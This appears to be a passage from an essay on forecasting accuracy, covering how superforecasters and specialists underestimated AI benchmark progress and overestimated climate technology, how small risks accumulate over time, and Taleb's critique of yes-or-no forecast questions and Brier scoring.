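The clearest recent case of underestimated change is in technology. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, gathered 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to forecast risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four concerned tests of AI systems. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

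| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because better language models raise scores on every test at once. A forecaster who underestimated the pace of AI would miss all four questions. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' about one in 500. Because they were linked, the joint chance implied by the superforecasters' answers could be anything up to 2.3%, and the four misses are closer to one large error than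 to four separate ones.

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests run between 2021 and 2023 by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who asked people to forecast AI scores on tests such as MATH. The actual results fell at the far edge of what both AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. In the second year, machine-learning researchers adjusted, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus was among the best calibrated, so not all forecasters made this error.

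Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the specialists 60 times as much.

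Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters on both AI and the climate. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about the climate, and the two groups scored about the same over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

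I think the AI misses are the best evidence in these records that forecasters underestimate change in general, because they were large, repeated and all in the same direction. But if forecasters were generally reluctant to expect change, they would have been too pessimistic about hydrogen as well.

### Why good forecasters are still surprised

As with election upsets, forecasters can give every possible change the right probability and still be surprised regularly. Suppose someone follows 20 independent possible changes, each with a 5% chance of happening this year. The chance that at least one happens is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). On average, one change a year will happen that had correctly been given a 5% chance.

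The border forecasts show the same thing. Non-specialists made 396 forecasts about border changes that later happened, of which 214 were below 50% and only 110 were above it. Yet overall, their average forecast was at most a few points too low. If a change happens in 23% of cases and nobody can say exactly which, a forecaster who is honest about the odds will usually give each one a probability below 50%.

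The 64% figure assumes that the changes are independent. If all 20 had a single cause, there would be a 95% chance of a quiet year and a 5% chance that all 20 would happen together. The average would still be one change a year, but the forecasts would look too high for long stretches and then far too low in the year when everything changed. The fall of the Communist governments of Eastern Europe at the end of the 1980s was something like this.

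Small risks also add up over time. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

The part in brackets is the chance of getting through one period without the event. Raising it to the power T gives the chance of getting through all T periods without it, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one event. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% risk of nuclear war each year comes to 63% over a century.

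They describe two shortcuts people take instead. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high because it counts centuries with two wars twice. Averaging them gives 1%, as if a century were no more dangerous than a year. People can also start from their first estimate and raise it too little as the period gets longer, which gives an answer between these two.

Tetlock and colleagues tested which of these their forecasters did by calculating what each person's 5-year forecast implied for 10 and 25 years. If the risk stays constant, someone who says 20% for 5 years should say 36% for 10 and 67% for 25, while adding would give 40% and 100%. The forecasters' answers were on average 8 points away from the constant-risk formula and 10 points away from the sum. Among people whose 5-year forecast was 10% or more, most of the later forecasts were lower than the formula implied.

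The 1997 group also estimated the chances that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat, and the error is clearer in these estimates. The table compares the group's average estimates with what its 10-year figures imply.

| Within | Nuclear specialists | Implied by their 5% | Everyone else | Implied by their 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
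| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' answers were roughly consistent with a steady risk. For the others' answers to be consistent, their 100-year figure would have to be far higher or their 10-year figure far lower. Part of the gap may come from averaging people who disagreed, because a group's average risk adds up more slowly over time than a steady risk does. If half the group thinks the risk is 26% a decade and the other half thinks it is zero, their average for a decade is 13%, but their average for a century can't go above 50%.

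The same effect explains why fewer borders changed than the formula predicts. In the first five years, 10% of the borders on the list changed. From that figure, the formula gives 41% over 25 years, but only 23% changed. A few borders were much more likely to change than the others and had mostly done so early, so the average risk fell afterwards. Forecasters who raised their estimates too slowly were therefore closer to what happened than if they had applied the formula to the average. The formula works for a single country whose risk stays the same, and a forecaster has to check that the risk is constant before using it.

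### Taleb's objection to yes-or-no questions

Taleb's more basic complaint about records like these, made in a 2020 article on binary forecasts and real-world payoffs, is that a yes-or-no question leaves out the size of the event, which often matters more than whether it happens. Even if a forecaster is right that there is a 5% chance of a war that kills more than a million people, we still don't know whether to prepare for one million deaths or fifty million.

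Suppose the sizes of wars above a threshold K follow a power law, in which the chance that a war is bigger than x is (K ÷ x)^α. The smaller α is, the more common enormous wars are. The average size of a war above the threshold is then:

average size = K × α ÷ (α − 1)

If K is a million deaths and α is 3, the average war above the threshold kills 1.5 million people, and one in a thousand kills more than ten million. If α is 1.1, the average is 11 million, and about one in 13 kills more than ten million. A 5% forecast of a war above the threshold gets the same score in both cases, although the expected number of deaths is about seven times higher in the second.

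The Brier score adds to the problem because it barely penalizes mistakes about small probabilities. Someone who says 0.1% when the true chance is 1% loses 0.00008 points on average. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 50% loses 0.01, over a hundred times as much. A forecaster can therefore concentrate on routine questions and ignore catastrophes with almost no penalty until one happens.

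Tetlock and colleagues concede much of this. They recommend the log score when rare disasters matter, and it treats the two mistakes as roughly equal, at 0.02 and 0.03 bits. In an example from their own data, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war by 2007 at 5%, compared with 13% from the others, and scored better because there was no war. If there had been one, their Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody can tell from one run of history which group was wiser. Even if the risk had been 5% every year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through the 25 years from 1997 without a nuclear war.

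But the log score covers only the probability of a rare event, not its size. Forecasters could describe the whole range of outcomes by answering a series of questions, such as the chance of more than one million, ten million and a hundred million deaths. Almost no recorded event has crossed the higher thresholds, though, so there would be hardly any way to check those forecasts.

In *False dichotomy alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied to Taleb that training people to estimate probabilities and warning about systemic risk are different jobs that don't interfere with each other. The tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that would settle within months or a few years. Their reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks tournaments are useless, but a weaker one to Taleb's worry that officials will treat a good record on small questions as a reason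 to trust forecasts about large ones. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions barely correlated with people's beliefs about the risk of human extinction.

Taleb had also argued, with the political scientist Mark Blyth, that long-range political forecasting is impossible. The nuclear forecasts count against that, since specialists were better than other well-educated people at identifying countries that acquired nuclear weapons up to 25 years later. The evidence from the border forecasts is more mixed, because specialists had no advantage there. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and that each side of the debate can explain away almost any result.

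They want both sides to state, before the next study, how likely they think each result is. Suppose the sceptics give a 10% chance to the study finding that experts keep a substantial advantage over 25 years or more, and their opponents give it 50%. If the study finds such an advantage, the result favours the opponents by five to one, and the sceptics have already agreed to revise their views accordingly.
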